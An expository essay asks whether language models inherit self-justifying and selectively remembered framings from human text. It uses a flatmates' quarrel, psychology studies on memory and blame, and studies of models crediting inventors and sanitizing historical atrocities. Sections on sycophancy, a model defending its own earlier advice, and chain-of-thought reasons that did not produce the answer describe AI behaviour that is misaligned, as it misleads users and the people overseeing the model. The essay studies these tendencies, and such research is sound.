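# Whether language models inherit self-justifying and selectively remembered framings from human text

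## What would it mean for a model to inherit a framing from human text?

Large language models learn to produce text by training on text written mostly by people. People often write to justify themselves, and they leave out some events when they record what happened. Researchers have asked whether models pick up these habits along with grammar and facts, and whether the habits then show in what models write about history, their users' quarrels and their own earlier answers.

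Marta and Owen share a flat. Owen agreed to pay the electricity bill on a Friday, and Marta agreed to send him her half by the Wednesday before. Her money arrived on Saturday. Owen paid the following Tuesday, and the company added a late fee. Marta then called him unreliable in front of his friends, and he did not speak to her for two days.

Marta says that Owen said he would pay the bill on Friday and didn't, so they got a fine, and that when she brought it up he sulked for two days. Owen says that Marta sent her half late, so the bill went out late, and that she then humiliated him in front of his friends.

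Almost every clause in both accounts is true, but Marta leaves out her own late payment and the audience of friends, while Owen leaves out his promise, the three days he held on to the money, and his silence. The wording also matters ("fine", "brought it up", "humiliated"), as does the order, since each account opens with the other person's lapse. Framing is the selection, order and wording that make one reading of the same events seem natural. Selective remembering is the part of framing that keeps or stresses the events that suit the teller and drops the rest. A self-justifying framing makes the teller's own conduct, choice or group look more reasonable than the facts warrant. Judging whether a framing is self-justifying therefore requires a record of the facts, like the list above, which doesn't exist for most real quarrels or for much of history.

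A model inherits a self-justifying or selectively remembered framing if it tends to produce that framing because the human text it was trained on did so. The difficult part is establishing that the training text caused the tendency.

### From text to answers

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Take the opening "I shouted at him because". A model might give "he" a probability of 0.55 and "I" a probability of 0.25. Training compares these numbers with what the writer actually put, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token: 0.60 if the passage goes on with "he", 1.39 if it goes on with "I". Over a whole text the penalty is

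$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, over and over, to make it smaller. If people who shouted mostly go on to blame the other person, the probability of "he" ends up high. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the passage is true or fair.

The same formula applies to Owen's side, though. A model that predicts well has to be able to continue his account as readily as Marta's. So next-token prediction can give a model both framings, but which one the model uses when it answers a question remains open.

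Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. Few developers publish that corpus, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of training a model family, which is documented in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The pretraining mix holds about 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76% of them, academic PDFs nearly 14% and program code about 7%, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%. People wrote most of this text, but the team chose what to include. It filtered out web pages that weren't in English and used a classifier to score the rest for quality, and the final mix has a much larger share of science and software than the web does.

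People did not write all of this text, either. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable web pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. Their growth rates imply that the share was roughly a tenth at the end of 2024, when Olmo 3's web data ends. A model trained on the 2026 web could pick up a slant from earlier models.

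Pretraining yields a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete. Given Marta's question, a base model might answer it, add a second question, or write the rest of a forum thread. Olmo 3's base models also went through a shorter "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens, more than half of them from sources the team labels synthetic. For one of these sources, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote Reddit posts and comments as multiple-choice questions.

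The stages that turn a base model into an assistant use yet another kind of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests and replies, about 2.3 million of them for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering. Real users wrote some of the requests, but other models wrote most of the replies. QwQ-32B wrote much of the mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 wrote the chat and safety replies. Training on such replies can pass a slant from one model to another without any person writing it down again. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 are both Chinese, for example, and the Olmo team removed examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values.

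Preference training pushes a model towards replies that people or a scoring model rate higher. In the classic version, people rank pairs of replies, a "reward model" learns to predict the rankings, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *From Tokens To Agents* notes that the preferences can also come from upvotes on Reddit or from AI evaluators. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred reply from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model instead of having anyone rank them, assuming that the larger model reasons better.

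The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced this stage, which rewards the model only when its answer proves correct. In Olmo 3, a program compares the model's mathematical result with a reference answer or runs its code against test cases. Open-ended chat has no reference answer, so a model judge (a language model that scores another model's outputs) gives a score between 0 and 1. For mathematics and code, the reward depends on the final result, not on whether the written reasoning led to it.

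Commercial developers disclose far less. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, as a mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds that the company may train on users' chats and coding sessions if the users allow it. An outsider cannot work out from descriptions like these who wrote the text used at any given stage of training.

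### Four behaviours

Suppose Owen's friends wrote about the quarrel on a dozen web pages and Marta's friends wrote nothing. A model later asked about the quarrel may repeat their slanted account, even though it has no user to please and no past conduct to defend. The same problem arises with wars and company histories wherever one side wrote most of the records.

Marta might instead describe the quarrel to a chatbot and ask whether she was in the wrong. If the reply accepts the "fine" and the sulking and reassures her, the model has adopted her slanted account. This is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or fair judgment. Because it protects the user's self-image, it is called social sycophancy. Agreeing with Marta is not always sycophantic, because she may be right. For factual claims, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement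 as sycophantic only if the claim is false and the model gives the correct answer under a neutral prompt, but quarrels can rarely be tested this clearly.

Now suppose the chatbot had advised Marta to confront Owen straight away, and she comes back with his side of the story. If the model keeps describing confrontation as the right course, it is defending its own earlier advice. This is the closest counterpart to self-justifying framing in people, because the conduct being defended is the model's own. Psychologists call a related pattern choice-supportive bias, which means rating or remembering an option more favourably because one chose it.

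A model may also give reasons that did not produce its answer. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. That reasoning might cite the late fee as the reason for siding with Marta when the model actually sided with her because she was the one asking. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons match what actually produced the answer. Post-hoc rationalisation is giving reasons for an answer that something else had already determined. Faithfulness is separate from fairness, since a model can invent reasons for a fair verdict, or can faithfully report an unfair reason such as "she is the user, so I will agree with her".

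These terms all come from descriptions of people, and some researchers object to applying them to models. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces "sycophant" to ancient Greece and points out that the historical idea presupposes a human who flatters for gain. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that models have no interests to advance and proposes "complacent" instead. The objection is fair when a term implies motives, but the definitions above don't require them. A model "defends" its advice if it produces text supporting that advice, whether or not anything in it wants to be right.

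### Four explanations

Inheritance from human text is only one of at least four possible explanations for each behaviour. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) gives the general idea that human-like characteristics may emerge in a model to the extent that it reflects patterns in human language, even though it never evolved under the pressures that shaped people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest a mechanism in *The Persona Selection Model*. To continue a story in which David writes a lukewarm reference for Linda because he wants the same job, a model has to represent what each of them wants. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or "personas", and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If the people behind those characters tend to excuse themselves, the Assistant might do so too. Marks and colleagues, who proposed this account at Anthropic, are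 unsure how complete it is.

Later training could also teach a tendency from scratch. If raters prefer replies that take their side, preference training rewards taking the rater's side, regardless of what the web text was like. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier work attributes sycophancy to this stage, usually without testing the stages before it. Anthropic lists it as an open question whether later training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text. A tendency learned from raters can have a human origin, but it would come from what people reward rather than how they write, so it falls outside inheritance as defined here.

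The context effect is a shift in a model's output caused by text earlier in the same conversation, regardless of what the model learned in training. The chatbot has only Marta's story as evidence, and a careful stranger who heard only that story would lean her way too. Models may also infer more from the conversation than it supports. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) argue in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that models take reports of what people did as signs of what people prefer, even when this doesn't logically follow. Someone who picks two dollars over one yen has revealed almost nothing about whether they prefer one dollar to one yen, yet a model might conclude that people like dollars.

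Tests for inherited framings may themselves be flawed. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) raises the concern that psychologists' standard choice problems are so widespread in existing datasets that a model may produce the human-like answer by matching patterns. A question that allows only "Owen" or "Marta" as the guilty party prevents the model from answering "both". A model used as a judge may also share the slant it is supposed to detect.

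The explanations come apart when someone changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| Explanation | Change the training text | Compare training stages | Change the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from human text | The tendency weakens with a less slanted pretraining corpus | Already there in the base model, and survives a swap of fine-tuning data | Persists across differently worded conversations |
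| Taught by later training | It follows the fine-tuning or preference data, and the pretraining corpus matters little | Weak or absent in the base model, then appears at a particular stage | Persists across differently worded conversations |
| Context effect | Little change | Can appear at any stage, once the model makes use of earlier text | Disappears without the earlier text, and may reverse if that text reverses |
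| Artefact of the test | Changes mainly if the test items occur in the corpus | Varies with how well the model handles the test format | Disappears with new wording, new answer options or a different scorer |

Real cases won't fit the table so neatly. Every model's ability to use a conversation comes from training, so a context effect and a learned tendency can work together. Marta's account may supply the slant, while training determines how far the model goes along with it. Synthetic data also make the top two rows harder to separate. If DeepSeek R1 learned a slant from the web and then wrote replies used to fine-tune Olmo 3, the slant could first appear in Olmo 3 at the fine-tuning stage and still come indirectly from human text.

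The cleanest experiment would pretrain the same model on two corpora that differ only in their slant. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call pretraining on different corpora "costly and unrealistic", so they instead fine-tune two base models on each of two datasets. A tendency that follows the base model suggests an origin in pretraining, and one that follows the dataset suggests an origin in fine-tuning. They repeat each run with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary by chance. Itzhak and colleagues also distinguish a latent bias from pretraining from the bias observed in a model's outputs. If that distinction holds, a base model that looks neutral may still have a tendency that fine-tuning reveals, which makes the second column of the table harder to interpret.

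A clear result from this design could show that a tendency comes from pretraining, but not that slanted human accounts caused it, because two base models usually differ in size, architecture and many features of their corpora.

### Why resemblance is not enough

Even if a model behaves like a self-justifying person, it doesn't follow that it inherited self-justification from human text. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) makes the parallel objection to treating a neural network as a model of human cognition just because it predicts human behaviour. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability, and neither brains nor large models can be inspected well enough to tell which mechanism is at work.

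Resemblance does count for something, and probability theory says how much. Write R for the observed resemblance, H for inheritance and A for a rival explanation. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(A \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid A)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(A)}.$$

Suppose a chatbot would side with Marta with probability 0.9 under inheritance and 0.8 under a context effect. Seeing it side with her raises the odds of inheritance over a context effect by a factor of only 1.125. Behaviour that the rival explanations do not predict is much stronger evidence. Marks and colleagues point to an assistant that explained the human craving for sugar with phrases such as "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A developer has little reason to train a model to describe itself as human, so the phrases more likely came from pretraining text. Siding with the user is much weaker evidence of inheritance, because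 preference training could easily reward it.

The absence of a human-like slant also doesn't show that a model never inherited one. The model may have learned the slant in pretraining and lost it in later training.

Some texts justify their authors, as Marta's account does, while others only describe self-justification, such as a novel that mocks a self-deceiving narrator or a psychology paper that reports the habit as an error. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that models may copy a bias even from text that labels it as one. If a model learned to excuse itself by reading psychology papers, that would not count as inheritance under the definition used here, because the papers describe the habit without having it. This matters in practice because removing every self-serving account from a corpus would leave those papers in place.

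## How self-justifying and selective is the writing that models learn from?

Marta and Owen are invented, but psychologists have collected many real stories like theirs. Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990), in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, asked people to write about a time when someone had angered them and a time when they had angered someone else. When people wrote as the perpetrator, they usually gave an understandable motive for what they had done and described the incident as isolated and over. When they wrote as the victim, they tended to describe the other person's behavior as arbitrary or senseless, and as part of a longer history of harm. Each person wrote both kinds of story, so the gap can't come from victims and perpetrators being different sorts of people.

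This doesn't show that anyone distorted the facts. The participants picked their own incidents, and they may have picked mild offences of their own and serious ones by other people. The researchers also had no independent record of what happened. They suggest that both sides could be honestly reporting what they saw. The victim may hold back anger through several provocations and then react to all of them, while the perpetrator notices only the last one and finds the reaction excessive.

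Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, avoided these problems by giving everyone the same story. Participants read it while identifying with either the victim or the perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. Both groups distorted it to about the same extent, and significantly more than control participants did, mainly by leaving out facts that didn't suit their role. Perpetrators emphasised the mitigating circumstances and their own kind actions, while victims emphasised the severity of the offence and played down anything good the perpetrator had done. The pattern appeared in all three studies, including one in which the researchers told some participants to be as accurate as possible. Since the participants had not done or suffered anything themselves, simply imagining themselves in a role seems to be enough to produce the distortion.

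The difference between victims and perpetrators has held up fairly well. McCarthy, Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Is the victim-perpetrator asymmetry stronger in situations where blame is being assigned?*, call it well established and cite four earlier papers. They expected people to slant their judgments more when told that the researchers wanted to know who was to blame, but the instruction made no difference in either study. Children's accounts also differ by role. Wainryb, Brehl and colleagues (2005), in *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, collected one victim story and one perpetrator story from each of 112 children, from preschool to tenth grade. The two kinds of story were equally long and described similar kinds of harm, but they differed significantly on several other measures.

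The gap can be modest, though. In one experiment in *I and My Friends are Good People*, people who imagined being rude rated the behaviour 0.39 standard deviations more favourably than people who imagined being treated rudely. With a difference that small, many "victims" are more lenient than many "perpetrators". Some judgments hardly depend on role. In *Do You Feel the Same?*, Frisch, Kneer and colleagues (2020) ran three preregistered experiments with 950 people and found that an act's outcome affected moral judgments about equally whether people imagined themselves as perpetrator, victim or bystander.

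### Memory for choices

People also slant their memories of what they chose. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked students to choose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates, each described by a list of good and bad features. For example, one roommate bragged about a parent's wealth but was good at resolving conflicts, while the other left dirty laundry around but lent out a car. Between 5 and 45 minutes later, the students said which person each feature had belonged to, or whether it was new.

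To score the answers, the researchers first worked out how far each student's memory favoured option A:

$$F_A = (p_A^{+} + p_B^{-}) - (p_A^{-} + p_B^{+}).$$

Here $p_A^{+}$ is the proportion of positive features that the student assigned to A, $p_B^{-}$ is the proportion of negative features assigned to B, and so on. They then standardised the scores and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B, so a score above zero means that memory favours the chosen option. The averages ranged from 0.22 standard deviations for the job candidates (142 students) to 0.44 for one group choosing roommates (172 students). In three of the five versions, students also assigned features they had never seen in a way that favoured their choice. Biased reading of the original list can't explain that, so at least part of the bias must arise during remembering.

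People choose what they already like, but that doesn't seem to fully explain why they remember their choices favourably. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather told some participants that they had chosen an option they had in fact rejected. These participants' memories favoured the option they believed they had chosen.

Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, reviewed this literature and found solid support for one kind of error, in which people are shown a feature on a recognition test and attribute it to the wrong option. Every study that looked for this error found it. The evidence that people selectively forget facts that count against their choice is much weaker. The one study in the review that focused on selective forgetting asked people to recall the options freely and found no effect.

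That complicates any simple account of training text, because people who write about a past choice recall it freely rather than take a recognition test. It also suggests that the omissions Stillwell and Baumeister found may reflect how people tell a story more than what they forget. Marta may remember perfectly well that she paid late, but her text omits the late payment either way, so the reason makes no difference to a model that learns from it.

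### Reasons and nations

The best-known evidence that people misreport their own reasons comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when asked. Critics have replied that the shoppers may have been partly right. If they looked from left to right and settled on the last pair because none stood out, then position mattered only through the order in which they looked. Later "choice blindness" experiments are harder to explain away. The experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for one they rejected, and many people then give reasons for choosing the rejected option.

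People also remember their own country's history selectively. In a survey that Henry Roediger and colleagues published in 2019, people from eight former Allied countries estimated what percentage of the Allied victory in the Second World War was due to their own country. The average estimates for the eight countries added up to 309%. There is no agreed record of the true shares, but they can't total more than 100%, so some of these estimates must be too high. Vanity may not be the whole explanation, since people know far more about their own country's war than about anyone else's.

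Listeners also remember stories selectively. In a study described in Live Science's *Justifying Atrocities Alters the Memory*, Americans heard accounts of torture and war crimes from American or Afghan soldiers. They remembered the justifications only when the soldier speaking was American. If listeners then retell such stories, they could pass on more of the excuses for their own side than for the other side.

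### Why people justify themselves

In 1957, Leon Festinger proposed the classic theory that holding inconsistent thoughts is unpleasant ("cognitive dissonance") and that people reduce the discomfort by changing one of them. Someone who believes they are considerate and has just been inconsiderate can decide that the act was justified. A finding from a 1993 study by Murray and Holmes, described in *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events*, fits this theory. People who were induced to doubt their partners created stories that made the doubt less threatening.

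One of the theory's standard experiments has not replicated well. Participants write an essay against their own opinion, and those who feel they freely agreed to do so should change their minds more than those who had no choice. In a replication published in 2024, with 39 laboratories and nearly 5,000 participants, writing the essay shifted people's opinions, but the feeling of choice, which the theory relies on, made no difference. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, acknowledge that the field's findings have generally fared poorly when many laboratories repeat them together. The failed prediction weakens one explanation of self-justification, but not the evidence that people's accounts differ by role.

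Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed a different explanation in 2011, that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. On this view, people look for reasons that support their own side and leave the other side to find the rest. Fiery Cushman argued in 2020 that rationalising can be useful, because much behaviour comes from habit, instinct or social norms, which may contain good information that the person can't put into words. For example, someone who never lends money to friends might only afterwards come up with the reason that loans spoil friendships, but that belief may still be true.

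These theories lead to different expectations about text. If Festinger is right, private diaries should contain self-justification. If Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory is right, more of it should appear in writing meant to persuade, which includes much of the web. If Cushman is right, people should also invent reasons when they have nothing to defend. The null result in McCarthy and colleagues is slightly at odds with the argumentative theory, since people who expect to be blamed should argue harder, but rating how harmful an act was is not quite the same as arguing about it.

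### Green bananas

People leave a good deal out of their writing because everyone already knows it, not to protect anyone's reputation. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in 2013. They pointed out that it is a problem for any system that learns about the world from text, because unusual events and properties appear far too often. For example, the phrase "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books.

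Colour is a clean test of whether language models copy the distortion, because people can say what colour things really are. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with phrase counts and with the predictions of language models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which are tiny by current standards. For objects with one typical colour, the models' predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with the phrase counts but only 0.40 with people's judgments, so they were closer to what people write about an object's colour than to what people see.

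A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the test with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). Phrase counts alone gave the right colour for 44% of the single-colour objects. The largest version of GPT-3 got 71% right, or 82% when the prompt included five worked examples. Google's largest PaLM model got 53% without examples and 81% with them. Across all objects, as PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with human judgments (with five examples) rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the phrase counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

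These models are old, but the result still counts against the simplest version of the inheritance story, in which a model repeats whatever appears most often in its training text. Liu and colleagues are careful about the explanation. They counted only colour words right next to the object, and they used books and Wikipedia rather than the models' actual training data. A sentence like "bananas turn yellow as they ripen" would not be counted, and the larger models may simply have been better at using such sentences.

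This is also why bananas are an easy case. The missing fact is somewhere in the text, everyone agrees on it, and no one has a reason to hide it. But Marta has a reason to leave out her late payment, and if Owen never writes down his side, a model can't recover it from the corpus at any scale.

### Must a good model copy its writers?

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that bias of this general kind is built in. His subject is harmful social bias, such as racism and sexism, but most of the argument carries over to self-justification. A language model is good to the extent that its probabilities match those of human text. The standard measure of the mismatch is

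$$D(P_{\text{human}} \,\|\, P_{\text{model}}) = \sum_{w} P_{\text{human}}(w) \log \frac{P_{\text{human}}(w)}{P_{\text{model}}(w)},$$

where $w$ ranges over possible texts. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that 70% of written accounts of flatmates' quarrels blame the other flatmate. A model with no mismatch would blame the other flatmate in 70% of the accounts it generated, and any attempt to be fairer would make it a worse model of the text.

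Resnik also thinks that, because human text comes from human minds, it would be "shocking" if models this good at predicting it had not captured important parts of the process that produces it. That process includes grammar and common sense, but also prejudice. For example, nurses work in healthcare by definition, and they often happen to wear blue at work. They are also statistically likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but it would be wrong to use that fact to guess who at a party is a nurse. Training gives the model no way to separate these three kinds of fact, because next-word prediction rewards them all in the same way.

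Resnik thinks later training doesn't solve this. Developers normally penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained state, because otherwise it may start producing gibberish that scores well. So they can push against a bias only as hard as they can without damaging everything else the model has learned. Resnik adds that the people who rate the model's outputs have biases of their own.

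Resnik's argument supports a weaker conclusion about model outputs than the paper's title suggests. A model that matches human text perfectly also reproduces the other 30% of accounts in proportion. Resnik concedes that he has no proof that models fail to encode the distinctions he cares about. He also assumes that pretraining uses a huge, unsystematic sample of human text, which is less accurate now that developers filter heavily and add synthetic data.

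The claim about hidden processes can also support the opposite conclusion. If a model learns how people come to write what they write, it might also learn that people complaining about a flatmate tend to leave out their own part. Such a model could discount Marta's story, much as the larger models overcame the problem of the green bananas. Experiments are needed to test whether it would use that knowledge when Marta asks for its opinion.

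Resnik's first-pass definition of bias also leaves out much of what matters in a quarrel. He defines it as

$$B = \frac{1}{D\big(P(o \mid a) \,\|\, P(o)\big)},$$

where $a$ is the input and $o$ the output, so bias is high when the input barely changes what the model says. A chatbot that blamed Owen whoever was asking would be very biased. One that blamed Owen when Marta asked and Marta when Owen asked would score low, although it would be telling both of them what they wanted to hear.

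### The record as self-narration

In *Understanding Humanity*, a blog essay written with a lot of help from Anthropic's Claude, Hargadon (2026) goes further than Resnik. He claims that the written record documents "human self-narration" rather than human behaviour. He argues that stories survive because they are useful to the people who tell them, whether or not they are true, and that a model trained on all of them should therefore be able to detect what the stories conceal.

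To test this, Hargadon gave seven AI systems the same prompt, which asked for eight to ten recurring patterns in how humans describe themselves. DeepSeek returned a refusal. The other six systems' answers largely overlapped: societies justify their hierarchies, generosity serves reputation, groups need enemies, and people present their motives as more moral than they are. Hargadon calls this overlap the strongest evidence his method produces.

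The models' agreement with Hargadon's theory is weak evidence for it, because the prompt had already supplied the theory, including evolutionary psychology and the distinction between what a story claims and what it unintentionally reveals. Any capable model can apply a framework it has been given. Claude also supplied the first set of answers and then wrote the comparison. Hargadon admits that the agreement could come from shared training data or shared exposure to evolutionary psychology, but he also counts DeepSeek's refusal as support for his thesis, so it is hard to see what would have counted against it. A better test would give some models a neutral prompt and others a rival theory, then check whether the same patterns appeared.

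His claim about the record is more plausible than his experiment, but it is too sweeping. He lists ledgers as part of the record, and a ledger is mostly not a story about its author. Program code and academic PDFs together make up about a fifth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Scientists have reputations to protect, but a table of melting points gives them little opportunity to justify themselves.

### The other side is in there too

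A corpus also holds victims' accounts, rebuttals, court records, investigative journalism and hostile biographies. This is a serious reply to both Resnik and Hargadon, because a model that learns from all of them has material to correct any one of them. But victims' accounts aren't neutral. Stillwell and Baumeister found that victims distort about as much as perpetrators. Combining the two sides' accounts still helps because they leave out different things. Marta's and Owen's accounts together cover almost the whole quarrel, but neither mentions the three days Owen held on to Marta's money.

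The correction also depends on both sides having written something, and on the model connecting the two texts. People killed in a massacre, for example, left no memoir of it. Histories that depend on memory, such as those based on interviews, may also be no better than the memories behind them, according to a chapter co-written by the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus.

Neither Resnik nor Hargadon estimates how much of the web is self-justifying. The psychology experiments can't provide an estimate, because they measure how people tell a story when a researcher asks for it. The published breakdown of Olmo 3's pretraining mix into web pages, PDFs and code doesn't provide one either. An estimate would need a sample of web pages, a way to pick out the ones in which authors describe their own conduct, and an independent record of what they did, because without that record a researcher could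 only count accounts that sound defensive.

The overall share may matter less than it seems, though. If only one token in a thousand of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion came from people defending themselves, that would still be 5.9 billion tokens, enough for a model to learn the habit. Through next-token prediction, a model learns how people write in a given situation. The share of slanted accounts among texts about quarrels is therefore more useful to know, and it could be very high even if almost none of the web is about quarrels.

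## Do models repeat selective versions of the past?

A model learns how people write in a given context, which includes the language they are writing in. Russia celebrates Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio with a Radio Day, while Italy credits Guglielmo Marconi, so Russian and Italian texts about radio probably differ in whom they mention. If a model has inherited both countries' selective memories, its answer should change with the language of the question.

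### Who invented the radio?

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 21 inventions and discoveries with rival claimants. They wrote an open question for each one ("Who invented X?") and questions that named two claimants ("Who invented X, A or B?"), then translated them into twelve languages. In June 2026 they put each of the 1,380 resulting prompts to eleven models, five times per model. Another language model then recorded which claimants appeared in each of the 75,896 usable answers and whether the answer treated the credit as disputed.

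About 60% of answers presented the question as fully contested, and 35% put one person first but mentioned a rival or a doubt. Only 4.6% gave a single inventor as settled fact, partly because more than four-fifths of the prompts already named two people. When the prompt named nobody, 11.2% of answers did so, compared with 3.1% when it named two. The rate also varied by invention, from zero for calculus to 23.6% for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting is much better known than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu.

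The language of the question clearly affected whom the models named. Popov came up in 85% of Russian-language answers about radio but only 48% of those in other languages.

| Claimant | Associated language | Answers naming him in that language | Answers naming him in the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
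| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Marconi (radio) | Italian | 100% | 98% |
| Newton (calculus) | English | 100% | 100% |
| Paulescu (insulin) | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
| Damadian (MRI) | English | 84% | 80% |

To combine all 49 main claimants, Guey and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which works with odds rather than percentages. If $p$ is the probability that an answer names someone, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. Asking in a claimant's own language multiplied those odds by 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43), after adjusting for answer length, the form of the question, and how prominent and publicly honoured the claimant is:

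$$\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{1-p_{\text{own}}} = 1.80 \times \frac{p_{\text{other}}}{1-p_{\text{other}}}.$$

With this ratio, someone who appears in 50% of answers in other languages would appear in 64% of answers in his own language. Famous inventors have almost no room to gain, since someone at 98% would only reach about 99%. The average rise across the dataset was 6.3 percentage points, so Popov's rise of 37 points is an extreme case.

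The result held up under several checks. Longer answers name more people, but answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter than the rest, so length doesn't explain the result. The model that coded the answers might have recognised a name more easily in its native script, but the effect also appeared among claimants whose languages use the Latin alphabet, with an odds ratio of 1.49. Coding the answers with a second model, from a different developer, gave a ratio of 1.67. Dropping any one invention left the ratio between 1.48 and 1.93, and dropping any one of the eleven models barely changed it.

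Magnetic resonance imaging was a negative control because all three of its main claimants are associated with English. English answers still named them 2 to 4 points more often than answers in other languages did. A gap of that size can evidently arise without rivalry between national memories, so there is some doubt about the smaller effects, such as Antonio Meucci's 6-point gain in Italian as inventor of the telephone. Popov's gain is far too large to dismiss this way.

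Romanian, Swedish and Danish have the fewest speakers of the twelve languages, and none of their four claimants gained more than a point in their home language. Two of the four were already near 95% in every language, so this result rests mostly on Paulescu and on Carl Wilhelm Scheele, the Swedish claimant to the discovery of oxygen. Plausibly, a model picks up a national memory only when a large body of text expresses it.

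Guey and colleagues tried to identify that text. They counted eight kinds of public honour for each claimant, such as a stamp, a statue or a national holiday, and found that the language effect grew with the number of honours. But Choe Yun-ui and the Swiss clockmaker Jost Bürgi gained 11 and 9 points despite having no recorded honours. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language explained very little of the effect.

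Guey and colleagues concede that the mechanism may just be co-occurrence, with "Popov" appearing near "radio" more often in Russian text than in other text. Learning which words go together is still one way to inherit a tendency. The bigger problem is that nobody measured the training text. An assistant might also have learned in later training to suit its answers to local readers, and so mention Popov because the question suggests a Russian user. The models answered in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the study can't separate the effect of reading Russian from the effect of writing it. Guey and colleagues propose fixing the language of the answer while varying the language of the question. That would separate the two effects, but a model could still be tailoring its answer to the user.

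### Famines, massacres and euphemisms

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested models on events that governments or political movements have denied or played down. Their dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual summary and a revisionist one. A language model wrote 11 kinds of request about each event, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Five medium-sized models answered, and three models acting as judges voted on whether each answer was closer to the factual summary or the revisionist one.

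With neutral prompts, the judges rejected from 10.6% of answers for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. They sorted the rejected answers into four grades. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of these fully endorsed the revisionist story. Many more were graded "sanitization (omission)", which covers answers that mention the event but remove or soften its worst facts. Ortu and colleagues give the example of describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict".

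Sanitization is the closest match to Marta's account of the quarrel, because a sanitized answer can mislead even when every statement in it is true. It made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's rejected answers, or about 6% of all its answers under neutral prompts. Ortu and colleagues call sanitization the dominant failure in all five models, but that is slightly too strong, since Grok-3-mini more often presented the two versions as equally valid.

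The headline rates also include errors that come from missing information. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals, and Soviet officials hid the disaster. One prompt asked for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union that year, without naming it. The model invented a dam collapse on a river. That answer is wrong, but it isn't the Soviet version of events. Missing information may also partly explain why the judges rejected 38% of answers about Guinea but only 11% of those about Germany and 12% of those about Russia and the Soviet Union. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models have fewer good sources for events with little documentation in English. The rejection rate doesn't distinguish between a model that inherited the regime's story because most of the surviving text about Guinea came from the regime and one that guessed because there was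 hardly any text.

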